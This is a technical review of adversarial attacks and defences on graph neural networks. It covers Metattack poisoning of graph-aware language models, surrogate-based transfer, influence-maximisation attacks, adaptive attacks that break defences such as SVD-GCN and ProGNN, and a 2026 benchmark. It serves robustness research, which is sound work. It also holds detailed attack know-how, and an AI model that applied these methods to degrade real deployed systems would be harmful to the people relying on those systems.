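A graph-aware language model makes the prediction itself, with the graph as part of its input. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues, 2025) tested two such models. LLaGA turns each node's neighbourhood into a sequence of fixed length, and GraphPrompter encodes the graph with a GAT. In both, a small network called a projector converts the result into input for the language model, whose weights stay fixed. The researchers retrained the projector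 on the altered graph to test poisoning, and kept the one trained on the clean graph to test evasion. The table gives accuracy (%) after Metattack changed 10% of the edges.

| Model | Graph | Clean | Poisoning | Evasion |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaGA | Cora | 89 | 79 | 44 |
| | Citeseer | 71 | 63 | 50 |
| | Pubmed | 90 | 89 | 73 |
| GraphPrompter | Citeseer | 70 | 65 | 56 |
| | Pubmed | 90 | 85 | 77 |

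In every row, evasion does more damage than poisoning. Zügner and Günnemann found the reverse for the GCN, where Metattack's flips did nearly all their harm by changing the trained weights. If both tests on LLaGA used the same flips, retraining on the altered graph recovered 35 of the 45 points lost on Cora. The parameter shift, which Metattack is designed to make as harmful as possible, would then have reduced the damage.

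Part of the difference may come from the number of labels. Olatunji and colleagues trained on 60% of the nodes, compared with 10% in the original Metattack experiments, so a few hundred flips had to outweigh far more correct examples. They ran each experiment only three times, with standard deviations of up to nine points, and their main comparison omits an ordinary GCN. Replacing LLaGA's language model with GraphPrompter's left LLaGA about as vulnerable as before.

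### Building a better surrogate

An attacker who doesn't know the target model can try to make the surrogate less idiosyncratic. *Surrogate Representation Learning with Isometric Mapping for Gray-box Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2021), from the group that later developed AtkSE and GraD, takes this approach. It starts from the observation that training a classifier gathers the nodes of each class into a cluster and loses much of the information about which nodes were close together in the graph. Two networks may arrange the clusters differently, so a node near the boundary with one class in the surrogate may be near a different class in the target. The attacker then pushes the node in the wrong direction.

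Their surrogate, SRLIM, is a two-layer GCN with an additional loss. For each pair of nodes, they add up feature distances along the shortest path between them and convert the total into a similarity $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. They do the same with the network's hidden representations to get $s'_{ij}$, and train the surrogate to minimise

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j}\left[s_{ij}\ln\frac{s_{ij}}{s'_{ij}} + (1-s_{ij})\ln\frac{1-s_{ij}}{1-s'_{ij}}\right],$$

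where $\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy and $\lambda$ here sets the weight of the new term. The sum is zero when the hidden layer preserves all the similarities. It covers every pair of nodes, so they compute it on small batches.

Liu and colleagues computed attacks on GCN surrogates and tested them on a GCN and on ChebNet, in which a single layer can combine information from several hops. The table gives the increase in misclassification rate, in percentage points, at a 5% budget. EpoAtk is a variant of Metattack that evaluates and recombines candidate flips to avoid errors caused by misleading gradients.

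| Attack | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, ChebNet | Cora, GCN | Cora, ChebNet | Cora-ML, GCN | Cora-ML, ChebNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Meta-Self | 6.3 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| EpoAtk | 7.2 | 1.8 | 10.7 | 3.4 | 10.7 | 1.3 |
| SRLIM | 7.9 | 2.4 | 11.9 | 4.5 | 11.7 | 1.4 |

Most of the damage disappears when the architecture changes. The clearest example is Cora-ML, where EpoAtk does two and a half times as much damage as Meta-Self to the GCN but less than half as much to ChebNet. Searching harder on the surrogate can evidently find flips that exploit its particular weaknesses, so the gain in $D_{\text{sur}}$ adds to the mismatch instead of carrying over to the target. Lingam and colleagues had the same problem when they solved their label-poisoning surrogate exactly.

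SRLIM uses EpoAtk's search, so the last two rows show what the new surrogate adds. Against ChebNet, it adds 0.6 points on Citeseer, 1.1 on Cora and 0.1 on Cora-ML. At a budget of 3% on Cora, SRLIM does slightly worse than EpoAtk. Liu and colleagues argue that even 0.1 points is significant here, but they give no measure of uncertainty. The gains against the GCN are about as large, 0.7 to 1.2 points, even though the surrogate and target already share an architecture in that case.

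SRLIM may therefore help for a different reason, which is that its additional loss mainly reduces the noise from random starting weights. In Liu and colleagues' plots, two GCNs with different starting weights arranged the nodes differently, while two SRLIM surrogates arranged them similarly. The argument for preserving the graph's structure also has a gap, because an ordinary target loses that structure during training, so a surrogate that keeps it is in one way less like the target.

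An attacker can also combine several surrogates. Suppose one flip raises the loss by 0.07 on a first surrogate and not at all on a second, while another flip raises it by 0.05 on both. An attacker using only the first surrogate would choose the first flip. Averaged over both surrogates, the second flip raises the loss more (0.05 against 0.035), and it is the safer choice against an unknown target. The evidence on ensembles is thin and comes mostly from defended models. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that adding a third model to the best pair made poisoning attacks only marginally stronger, and that no combination was clearly best for evasion.

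Edge flips that fool a hardened model may not fool an ordinary one. In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, attacks computed on the paper's own robust network were strong against other robust models but weak against undefended or weakly defended ones.

All of these tests use homophilous graphs, where most neighbours belong to the same class. On such graphs, Metattack mostly inserts edges between classes, which harm almost any model that averages over neighbours. This shared weakness could account for much of the transfer. In heterophilous graphs, such as networks of predators and prey, neighbours mostly differ in class. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) shows that effective attacks on homophilous graphs increase heterophily, but that on heterophilous graphs, whether they increase or decrease it depends on the degrees of the nodes.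 An attacker there has no simple rule that works against every target, so the choice of surrogate probably matters more.

### What predicts transfer, and can theory bound the gap?

For ordinary classifiers, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies two conditions that help to explain transfer in both evasion and poisoning. The gradients of the surrogate and the target should point in similar directions, and the target's loss should be sensitive to its input. A short calculation shows why. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the attack loss with respect to the data on the surrogate and the target. An attacker who can move the data by a small distance $r$ moves it along $g_s$, and the target's loss then rises by about

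$$r\,\frac{g_t^{\top} g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert} = r\,\lVert g_t\rVert\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. The attack fails if the gradients are perpendicular or if the target hardly reacts to any change. A target with strong text features may be of the second kind, which would make it hard to attack even with a well-matched surrogate.

This reasoning applies less well to edges, because flipping an edge is not a small change. In the toy model, the derivative of the trained weight at $a = 0$ is $+1/9$ on the surrogate and $+1/18$ on the target that gives the edge half the weight. The gradients point in the same direction, but inserting the whole edge lowers the surrogate's trained weight by $1/6$ and leaves the target's unchanged.

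One can avoid gradients and compare whole flips. Suppose that, for every allowed set of flips, the attacker's prediction $\hat D_{\text{sur}}$ differs from the damage to the target by at most $\eta$. Let $\hat S$ be the set with the highest prediction and $S^*$ the set that would do the target the most harm. Then

$$D_{\text{tgt}}(\hat S) \;\ge\; \hat D_{\text{sur}}(\hat S) - \eta \;\ge\; \hat D_{\text{sur}}(S^*) - \eta \;\ge\; D_{\text{tgt}}(S^*) - 2\eta.$$

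The attacker loses at most $2\eta$ compared with someone who knows the target completely. If greedy search finds a set whose predicted effect is below the maximum, that shortfall is added to the $2\eta$. But $\eta$ has to cover both the prediction error and the mismatch between surrogate and target for every possible attack, and a gray-box attacker cannot measure it without the target. Chen and colleagues' bound for influence functions on an SGC limits only the prediction error and is already very loose.

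More specific theory exists for attacks on features. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, consider a GCN without its nonlinearities, hold the weights fixed, and change the features by a matrix $\Delta X$. With $L$ layers, the scores before the softmax change by $\hat A^L\,\Delta X\,W$. They look for the $\Delta X$ that makes this change largest when the squares of its entries may add up to at most $\gamma$, and prove that a solution is

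$$\Delta X^* = \sqrt{\gamma}\;v\,w_1^{\top}, \qquad v_i \propto \sqrt{d_i + 1}.$$

The unit vector $v$ depends only on the graph and gives the amount by which to change each node. It appears because $\hat A v = v$ and multiplying by $\hat A$ makes no other vector longer, so a change spread over the nodes in this way passes through any number of layers without shrinking. The vector $w_1$ depends only on the model and is the combination of features to which the weights respond most strongly.

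This result bounds how well the attack transfers to a target that is another linear network with the same $\hat A$ but different weights. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the two models' vectors $w_1$, the surrogate's attack causes at least $\cos^2\varphi$ times the largest possible squared change in the target's scores. At an angle of 30 degrees, for example, it causes at least 75% of that maximum.

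In Mafi and colleagues' experiments on two graphs with continuous features, the attack transferred to a GAT, GraphSAGE, APPNP and another architecture with 97% to 104% efficiency. These networks are not linear, and some do not use $\hat A$, so the transfer is better than the theory can explain. Replacing either vector with a random one made the attack four to five times weaker, which confirms that the attack needs both vectors.

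Edge flips do not separate in this way. With fixed weights, a flip changes the scores of an SGC by $(\hat A'^2 - \hat A^2)XW$, so its effect depends on how the change in the graph combines with the features of particular nodes. In a poisoning attack, the weights of the surrogate and the target also change, each through its own training run. A comparable bound for edges would have to limit the difference between these two changes in weights, which the separation principle omits because it holds the weights fixed.

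## Can influence be estimated without training a surrogate?

An attacker can decide which nodes matter without training a surrogate, by estimating from the graph alone how strongly one node's features affect another node's prediction. Deciding how to change those nodes' features still takes some knowledge of a trained model. The estimates also hold the target model's weights fixed, so they suit evasion attacks and do not predict the effect of retraining.

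### Influence between nodes

In earlier sections, influence meant the effect of training data on the weights a model learns. Here it means the effect of node $i$'s features on node $j$'s output in a trained model, usually measured by the derivative $\partial H_j/\partial X_i$, where $H_j$ contains node $j$'s scores before the softmax.

In a network with $L$ layers, the features of $i$ reach $j$ along paths of $L$ steps, where a step may also stay at the same node. Each path multiplies the features by the weights of its edges and by the model's weight matrices, and the ReLUs block some of the signal on the way. Which signals they block depends on the features and the trained weights. Keyulu Xu and colleagues avoided this difficulty in 2018 by supposing that every ReLU opens at random, independently and with the same probability. If $q$ is the probability that a whole path is open, and each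 layer takes a plain average over a node and its neighbours, the expected influence is

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial X_i}\right] = q\,[M^L]_{ji}\;W^{(1)}\cdots W^{(L)}.$$

The entry $M_{ji}$ is $1/(d_j+1)$ if $i$ is $j$ itself or a neighbour of $j$, and 0 otherwise. $M$ therefore describes a random walk that chooses each step uniformly from the current node and its neighbours, and $[M^L]_{ji}$ is the probability that a walk of $L$ steps from $j$ ends at $i$. The product of weight matrices is the same for every pair of nodes, so an attacker can compare influences without knowing the weights.

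Suppose a graph consists of a hub and three outer nodes, each connected only to the hub. For a two-layer network, a walk from an outer node ends at the hub with probability $3/8$, while a walk from the hub ends at a given outer node with probability $3/16$. So the hub affects each outer node twice as strongly as that node affects the hub, whatever the features and weights are.

Assuming that ReLUs activate randomly and independently, which they do not in a real GCN, in effect replaces the GCN with a linear network scaled by $q$. The attacker therefore no longer needs the surrogate's weights but still relies on its linearity.

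### Choosing nodes to change

*Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) uses these walks to attack a model whose weights and predictions the attacker cannot see. Its basic method scores each node by its total influence, $\sum_j [M^L]_{ji}$, which is $25/16$ for the hub in the example and $13/16$ for each outer node. But this total can count influence on the same node many times. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (Ma, Deng and Mei, 2021) addresses this by working out when each node's prediction changes.

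Their attacker chooses a small set $S$ of nodes, excluding those with the highest degrees, and adds the same vector $\epsilon$ to the features of each. Let $g_k$ be the amount by which $\epsilon$ would raise the score of class $k$ if it reached a node undiluted. At node $j$, the score changes by $g_k$ times the total influence of $S$ on $j$. Suppose the model classifies $j$ correctly at first, with its true class $c_j$ ahead of class $k$ by $m_{jk}$. The prediction becomes wrong once

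$$\sum_{i\in S}[M^L]_{ji} \;>\; \tau_j, \qquad \tau_j = \min_{k:\,g_k>g_{c_j}} \frac{m_{jk}}{g_k-g_{c_j}}.$$

The threshold $\tau_j$ is high if the model is confident about $j$ or if $\epsilon$ barely favours a wrong class over the right one. If $\epsilon$ favours no wrong class, the threshold is infinite.

This has the form of a linear threshold model, which is used to study how behaviour spreads through a social network. In an example of such a model, a person adopts a product once enough of their contacts have. Influence maximisation means choosing the first adopters so that the product spreads as far as possible. The attack is simpler in one respect, because a misclassified node does not go on to influence others, but Ma and colleagues prove that the problem is still NP-hard, even for an attacker who knows every threshold. A black-box attacker doesn't know the thresholds, because they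 depend on the target's weights.

Treating the thresholds as random helps with both problems. If $F_j$ is the cumulative distribution of $\tau_j$, the expected number of misclassified nodes is

$$h(S) = \sum_j F_j\Big(\sum_{i\in S}[M^L]_{ji}\Big).$$

Ma and colleagues show that $h$ is submodular if every $F_j$ is concave for non-negative values, that is, if larger positive thresholds are never more likely than smaller ones. A function is submodular if adding a node to a set increases the function's value at least as much as adding the same node to any larger set that contains the original set.

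Suppose two candidate nodes each have an influence of 0.2 on node $j$. If the threshold is known to be 0.3, choosing the first candidate gains nothing and adding the second flips the prediction, so a greedy attacker may miss the pair. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.3, the first candidate flips the prediction with probability $2/3$ and the second adds only $1/3$. By a standard result, choosing the best node at each step then achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase in $h$. Metattack's greedy search has no such guarantee. The guarantee applies to the expected damage under the assumed distribution, not to the damage to a particular target.

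Ma and colleagues concede two approximations. They maximise an expectation, and the actual number of errors would be close to it on a large graph if the thresholds were independent, but neighbouring nodes have correlated predictions. They also pick simple distributions that probably differ a lot from the real ones. With thresholds uniform up to a cap $a$, the attacker maximises

$$\sum_j \min\Big(\sum_{i\in S}[M^L]_{ji},\; a\Big),$$

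so influence on a node stops counting once it reaches $a$. This version is called InfMax-Unif, and its cap is 0.01. A second version, InfMax-Norm, assumes a normal distribution. To check the concavity condition, they trained a GCN on Cora 1,000 times and estimated the thresholds of randomly chosen nodes. In most cases, larger positive thresholds were indeed less common.

In the experiments, the attacker changed 1% of the nodes, about 27 on Cora. With the top tenth of nodes by degree off limits, InfMax-Unif lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 85.5% to 68.8%. Perturbing random nodes lowered it to 77.6%, so nearly half of the damage came from the perturbation rather than the choice of nodes. Choosing nodes by total influence did only slightly better than random choice (75.7%) and worse than taking the permitted nodes with the highest degree (73.4%). The cap therefore matters more than the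 influence estimates on their own. The 2020 paper had already improved on total influence with hand-made corrections that spread out the chosen nodes. These reached 70.0%, so the formal analysis lowered accuracy by about one more point here.

The attack also used surrogates, though it chose nodes from the graph alone. To build $\epsilon$, Ma and colleagues trained 20 GCNs on other splits of the data and found the 2% of features with the largest average gradients. They then shifted each of these features up or down by 10, although Cora's features normally lie between 0 and 1.

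### Choosing nodes and features together

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GAIM*, go back to a surrogate so that they can tailor the feature changes to each node. They train an SGC, in which a change $\epsilon$ to the features of $i$ alters the lead of class $k$ over class $c$ at node $j$ by

$$[\hat A^L]_{ji}\;\epsilon\,(W_k - W_c),$$

where $W_k$ is the column of $W$ for class $k$. This is linear in $\epsilon$, so finding the best change takes no search. The attacker moves each feature to its upper or lower limit, whichever helps, and keeps the few changes that help most. The altered features stay within their normal range.

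A node's score is the largest number of nearby nodes that such changes can push into the same wrong class. Yang and colleagues require a single class because changes aimed at different classes could cancel when combined. They build the final perturbation from the changes that recur most often across those neighbours. A neighbour already counted towards one candidate's score is not counted towards another's, which discourages redundant choices much as the cap does.

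They also reran the earlier methods. The table gives accuracy (%) after changes to 1% of the nodes, excluding the 10% of nodes with the highest degree.

| Tests | Choice of nodes | Cora, GCN | Cora, GAT | Pubmed, GCN | Pubmed, GAT |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ma and colleagues | No attack | 85.5 | 87.7 | 85.7 | 85.2 |
| | Random | 77.6 | 71.5 | 79.1 | 72.8 |
| | Total influence | 75.7 | 69.6 | 78.1 | 71.5 |
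| | InfMax-Unif | 68.8 | 55.9 | 69.5 | 53.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | No attack | 86.3 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.1 |
| | Random | 82.6 | 71.6 | 81.3 | 66.1 |
| | Total influence | 80.7 | 66.4 | 80.7 | 78.8 |
| | InfMax-Unif | 83.5 | 52.7 | 81.8 | 78.5 |
| | GAIM | 67.6 | 61.2 | 61.1 | 47.8 |

In the rerun, InfMax-Unif did less damage than random choice in three of the four columns. Yang and colleagues say they copied the original settings and do not explain the difference. A weaker perturbation may be the cause, since random nodes also did less damage to the GCN than in the original tests. A weaker perturbation raises the thresholds, which makes a cap of 0.01 too low. Ma and colleagues had found that total influence, which has no cap, sometimes worked better against a GCN when the perturbation was very small.

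GAIM beats every other method in the rerun except on Cora with a GAT. Much of its advantage seems to come from the tailored features. When it used one perturbation for all nodes, the GCN's accuracy on Cora was 77.7% instead of 67.4%. On Reddit, a graph with 232,965 nodes, GAIM lowered a GCN's accuracy from 94.1% to 73.1% by changing 0.1% of the nodes. The limits there were the largest and smallest values of any feature in the data, so the changes could be very large.

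### Scoring edge flips with labels

The attacks above change features, whereas *Efficient, Direct, and Restricted Black-Box Graph Evasion Attacks* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to edge flips at a single target node. It uses label propagation, an older classification method with no weights to train. Label propagation starts with the known labels and repeatedly replaces each node's label vector with a weighted average over its neighbourhood. With a GCN's edge weights and $L$ rounds, the influence of node $u$'s label on node $v$ is $[\hat A^L]_{vu}$, which is the product of the edge weights along each $L$-step path from $u$ to $v$, summed over all such paths.

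To move the target $v$ from its class $c_v$ to class $k$, the attacker looks for flips that maximise

$$\sum_{u:\,c_u=k}[\hat A'^L]_{vu} \;-\; \sum_{u:\,c_u=c_v}[\hat A'^L]_{vu}.$$

This is Nettack's score, except that the depth can be any $L$ and a table of class labels replaces $XW$, the node features multiplied by the surrogate's learned weights.

The replacement is exact for a linear network only if the weights turn every node's features into the same positive score for its own class and zero for all the others. Wang and colleagues state the zero scores as an assumption. They assume the equal positive scores implicitly, by dropping a factor that they call constant although it depends on the features and class of $u$. As a result, a paper in a citation graph counts the same whether its vocabulary is typical of its topic or ambiguous.

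At each step, the attacker considers adding edges to nodes of class $k$ and deleting edges to nodes of class $c_v$, then makes the best flip. To save computation, Wang and colleagues update only the target's degree after a flip and ignore the change in the other endpoint's degree. In a ten-node example, this gives a score of −0.273 instead of the exact −0.277. Across their experiments, the shortcut changed success rates by less than two percentage points and was 10 to 100 times as fast.

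Instead of a surrogate, the method requires labels for every node within $L$ hops of the target node. An attacker who lacks these labels can query the target model and use its predictions, which again changed success rates by less than two points.

Against a two-layer GCN on Cora, the new attack moved 81% of target nodes to the chosen class with two flips, 94% with four and 98% with six. Nettack moved 85%, 96% and 97%. (Another comparison in the paper gives 90%, 93% and 95% for the new attack, but these figures match its results for an SGC on the arXiv graph and are probably a copying error.) The new attack took about 0.1 seconds per node and Nettack took 1.5 seconds. Across the three citation graphs, the new attack was 5 to 50 times as fast as Nettack. On arXiv, where Nettack ran out of memory, the new attack succeeded against a GCN for 65% of targets with two flips and 82% with ten.

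Avoiding a surrogate helped most against deeper targets. Against a four-layer GCN on Cora, the attack succeeded on 93% of nodes with four flips, while flips that Nettack computed on a two-layer surrogate succeeded on 80%. The attacker must know the target's depth to get this benefit.

The attack still assumes that the target aggregates like a GCN, because it uses the GCN's aggregation rule, $\hat A$. With six flips per node on Cora, the success rate was 98% against the GCN, 82% against an SGC, 66% against a GAT and 67% against JK-Net, which combines the outputs of all its layers. Removing the surrogate's weights removes one source of mismatch with the target, but the difference in architecture remains.

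Attackers who can query the target model many times do not need to assume an architecture. *Let Graph be the Go Board* (2022) trains an attacker by reinforcement learning to add malicious nodes, and Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *EvA*, use an evolutionary algorithm to search directly over edge flips. Without queries, a surrogate is harder to avoid. *Blackknife* (2026), a rewiring attack on graphs with several types of node and edge, makes no queries but trains a surrogate on the labels and immediate neighbourhoods of a batch of targets. The paper lists this as a limitation.

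### Attacks from the graph's spectrum

Mafi and colleagues derived the best feature attack on a linear network from the eigenvectors of $\hat A$. It changes each node's features in proportion to $\sqrt{d_i+1}$. Random walks lead to a similar pattern. After many steps on a connected graph, a walk is at node $i$ with probability proportional to $d_i+1$ wherever it began, so with enough layers a node's total influence depends only on its degree.

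For a single target $t$, the degrees are no longer enough. The best change to node $i$ is proportional to $[\hat A^L]_{it}$, the same path weight that appears in GAIM and in the label-based attack. The direction of the change in feature space is $W_k - W_c$, the difference between the weights for the strongest wrong class and the true class. Computing this requires the weights $W$ but no gradients, and Mafi and colleagues classify their attack as white-box. A gray-box attacker would have to get the weights from a surrogate.

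On Cora, the attack succeeded for 23.0% of nodes with five feature changes made directly to each target, compared with 19.5% for Nettack restricted to features. It took 5 milliseconds per node instead of 352. When the attacker could change every node's features on Cora-ML, the closed form performed worse than projected gradient descent. It lowered a GCN's accuracy by 57.4 points, while 40 steps of projected gradient descent with the same budget lowered it by 76.2.

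Mafi and colleagues found near-perfect transfer on graphs with continuous features, but this depended on different architectures learning similar feature directions. On Cora and Citeseer, whose features are binary, the architectures did not learn similar directions, and the attack lowered the accuracy of other architectures by only 21% to 69% as much as it lowered the source model's. The part of the attack that comes from the graph was equally correct in both cases.

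### What happens if the owner retrains

In the one-weight model, the candidate edge leaves the test node's representation unchanged, so a method based on feature influence would give the edge a score of zero. Yet retraining with the edge raises the test loss by 0.069.

As with Nettack, ignoring retraining probably matters little in a direct attack on one node. It would matter far more in an untargeted poisoning attack like Metattack, which works mainly by changing the trained weights. Retraining might also undo some feature attacks, because a model trained on the altered data could learn to rely less on the distorted features.

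The graph alone contains some information about retraining. Path weights show which flips reach labelled nodes and can therefore change what the model learns. But the direction in which the model's parameters then move depends on the training gradients and the Hessian, which the attacker has to fit a model to compute.

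## What do these attacks show about defended models?

Defences widen the mismatch between the surrogate and the target model. The attacker usually computes the flips on an undefended surrogate, and the defended model may filter them out. If accuracy then stays high, the defended model may be robust, or the attacker may have chosen flips suited to the surrogate instead.

In the one-weight model, the harmful edge joins node $t$, with feature 1, to a node with feature $-1$. If the owner deletes every edge between nodes whose features differ by more than 1.8, this edge disappears before training, the weight stays at $2/3$, and the flip that raised the surrogate's test loss by 0.069 has no effect. An attacker who knows the rule can instead join $t$ to two nodes with feature $-\tfrac12$. Both edges pass the filter and together cancel $t$'s feature, so the weight falls to $\tfrac12$ as before. The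 defence only doubles the number of flips the attacker needs, but a test with the original edge would suggest that it stops the attack completely.

### Four kinds of defence

GCN-Jaccard works like the filter in this example. Before training, the owner computes the Jaccard similarity of each pair of connected papers by dividing the number of words that both contain by the number that at least one contains. Two papers with 20 words each and two in common score $2/38$, or about 0.05. The owner then removes every edge that scores below a threshold. This works against Nettack and Metattack because both tend to connect dissimilar nodes, but it cannot restore edges that an attacker has deleted.

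SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns,

$$A = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0,$$

and the defence keeps only those with the largest singular values $\sigma_i$. Large, densely connected groups produce large values, while a stray edge between two groups contributes mostly to small ones. Take two groups of ten nodes, with each node linked to itself and to everyone in its own group. Two patterns describe this graph exactly. If the attacker inserts one edge between the groups, the best approximation with two patterns gives that edge a weight of about 0.19 instead of 1. It also adds weak links, of about 0.09, from each endpoint to the rest of the other group.

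ProGNN learns a new graph while it trains the network, alternating between updates to the network's weights and updates to the edge weights. The loss favours edges that help the network classify the labelled nodes. It also favours a graph that is sparse, low-rank and close to the original, and in which neighbours have similar features.

The fourth approach, robust aggregation, changes how a node combines its neighbours' messages without changing the graph. Soft-Median-GDC replaces the weighted mean with a smooth version of the median. Suppose a node and its three neighbours all have feature 1, and the attacker adds a neighbour with feature $-1$. The mean drops to 0.6, but the median is still 1. The protection ends once the fake neighbours are in the majority. With five fake neighbours, Nettack's usual budget for a node of degree three, the median is $-1$ and the mean is only $-0.11$.

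### Adaptive attacks on seven defences

Researchers on image classifiers had already found that many published defences failed against attacks designed for them. Mujkanovic and colleagues brought this kind of test to graph networks. Before running any experiments, they surveyed 49 papers that proposed defences, sorted them by mechanism, and chose seven defences to test. Besides the four above, they tested RGCN, GNNGuard and GRAND. GNNGuard filters edges between dissimilar nodes inside every layer, and GRAND trains on randomly altered copies of the features and rewards consistent predictions.

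For each defence they designed an adaptive attack, which uses full knowledge of the model and its defence, and compared it with attacks computed on an ordinary GCN. Untargeted attacks could change up to 15% of the edges in Cora-ML or Citeseer. Attacks on single nodes could flip up to twice as many edges as the node had neighbours. They tested both evasion and poisoning, but for single nodes they tested poisoning only by retraining on graphs from evasion attacks. To avoid dismissing a defence because of poor settings, they tuned each defence and the undefended GCN to be more robust without losing clean accuracy.

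For untargeted attacks, accuracy under the strongest attack at each budget was plotted against the budget. The measure was the area between this curve and the accuracy of a plain network that ignores the edges. Once the curve falls below the plain network's accuracy, that network is the better choice. For attacks on single nodes, the measure was the whole area under the curve.

On average, these areas were 40% smaller under adaptive attacks than under transferred ones. The 40% is a share of the defence's advantage over the plain network, not a drop in accuracy points. For example, if the plain network scores 60% and a defence scores 75% under a transferred attack, an adaptive attack that lowers the defence's accuracy to 69% removes 40% of its advantage.

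Almost half the defences did worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the others did about as well. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their developers had reported. GRAND also did better on Citeseer than on Cora-ML, which is a concern because researchers developed most defences on these two graphs.

The most effective edge flips depended on the defence. Deletions were unusually useful against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, while SVD-GCN was vulnerable to new edges at high-degree nodes. An attacker who computes flips on a plain GCN has no reason to look for either pattern.

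### How SVD-GCN appeared robust

SVD-GCN defeated the usual attacks for two reasons. Nettack, which needs no gradients, used its budget on edges that the low-rank approximation removed. Gradient attacks chose edges largely by numerical error, because differentiating through an SVD is numerically unstable. The derivative of a singular vector involves dividing by differences between squared singular values, so it becomes enormous when two values are nearly equal. In the example with two groups, both large singular values are 10, so the division is by zero, even though the approximated matrix changes smoothly when an edge is added.

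Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the unstable step with an approximation while searching for flips. If $\delta A$ contains the attacker's changes and $\mathrm{LR}$ is the low-rank approximation, they used

$$\mathrm{LR}(A + \delta A) \approx \mathrm{LR}(A) + \delta A \circ W(A),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. $W(A)$ is large for pairs of nodes that are prominent in the main patterns of the clean graph, since the approximation is least likely to remove an edge between them. The right-hand side is linear in $\delta A$, so its gradient is stable and directs the attacker towards edges that will survive. They used this shortcut only to find the flips, and tested those flips on the unmodified defence.

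The strongest untargeted attack reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to below 24% with a budget of 2%, or about 160 edge flips. SVD-GCN's developers had tested their own adaptive attack, which did much less damage even though it could add fractional edges throughout the graph. The new attack took about three days to develop, while the first working attack on GCN-Jaccard took half an hour.

### Why a failed attack proves little

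Let $\mathrm{Acc}(A')$ be the accuracy of a defended model trained on the altered graph $A'$. Its robustness to poisoning is its accuracy under the worst allowed attack,

$$\rho = \min_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \mathrm{Acc}(A').$$

Any altered graph $\hat A$ that an attacker finds gives an upper bound on the model's worst-case accuracy, $\rho \le \mathrm{Acc}(\hat A)$. A successful attack therefore proves that the model is vulnerable, but a failed one doesn't show how much damage a better attack would do. Wrong signs, noisy gradients and wasted flips all loosen the bound, so a defence can appear stronger just because it makes the attacker's calculation harder.

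Metattack and Metacon barely harmed ProGNN. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the flips from their first attacks on it worked only if the owner trained with the same random starting weights the attack had used. To get past this, they optimised the flips against several models with different starting weights and dropped the low-rank term while computing gradients. Their results are still only upper bounds on robustness, so a better attack might also break the defences that held up in their tests.

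### A larger benchmark in 2026

In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) tested gray-box attacks on single nodes in more than 453,000 experiments. They compared seven attacks on four undefended architectures and nine defended models (eight according to the abstract), using six graphs and budgets of one to five flips. One attack, L1D-RND, was their own naive baseline, which chooses edges from node degrees and features without training a surrogate.

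Many earlier studies had attacked models with fixed settings. Ngo and colleagues tuned every target and surrogate on clean validation data, as an owner normally would, and averaged the results over five data splits with three runs each. Tuning often made models on Cora and Citeseer more vulnerable. For one attack on GIN, a network that sums its neighbours' messages, tuning changed the misclassification rate under poisoning by an average of 15 percentage points. On Pubmed, tuning sometimes made models less vulnerable, especially GraphSAGE.

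The choice of target nodes also mattered. Most studies had followed Nettack in choosing ten nodes that the model classified with high confidence, ten near the decision boundary and 20 at random. In citation graphs, few nodes chosen this way have many neighbours. The benchmark chose ten nodes each for high degree, low degree, high confidence and low confidence, plus ten at random. Even without a defence, attacks changed the predictions for only 5% to 28% of the high-degree nodes. This is partly because the budget was fixed, and five flips are a small change to a node with 50 neighbours. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked single nodes, the number of flips needed was usually proportional to the node's degree.

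The table gives the percentage of target nodes misclassified after a poisoning attack with one edge flip. FGA flips the edges with the largest gradients, SGA searches a small subgraph around the target, and GOttack selects nodes by their position in local patterns of edges.

| Attack | Cora, GCN | Cora, GNNGuard | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, GNNGuard | Pubmed, GCN | Pubmed, GNNGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
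| L1D-RND | 15.5 | 6.9 | 16.3 | 4.8 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
| FGA | 30.0 | 7.5 | 31.9 | 4.4 | 35.3 | 4.8 |
| Nettack | 33.5 | 7.5 | 36.4 | 6.0 | 34.1 | 4.4 |
| PGD | 31.7 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 3.2 | 33.6 | 4.3 |
| PRBCD | 32.8 | 8.9 | 34.3 | 3.2 | 29.6 | 5.6 |
| SGA | 29.3 | 9.6 | 25.2 | 4.8 | 34.1 | 4.9 |
| GOttack | 33.3 | 10.3 | 34.3 | 4.8 | 35.6 | 4.9 |

The optimised attacks do far more damage than the naive baseline against the GCN, but the differences almost disappear against GNNGuard, where the baseline has the highest rate on Pubmed. The standard deviations are two to seven points, so the order of the attacks on GNNGuard means very little. The baseline was the strongest attack in 18 of 45 poisoning settings across all the tests of defended models on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. One would expect this if the optimised attacks rely on details of a surrogate that the defended models do not share.

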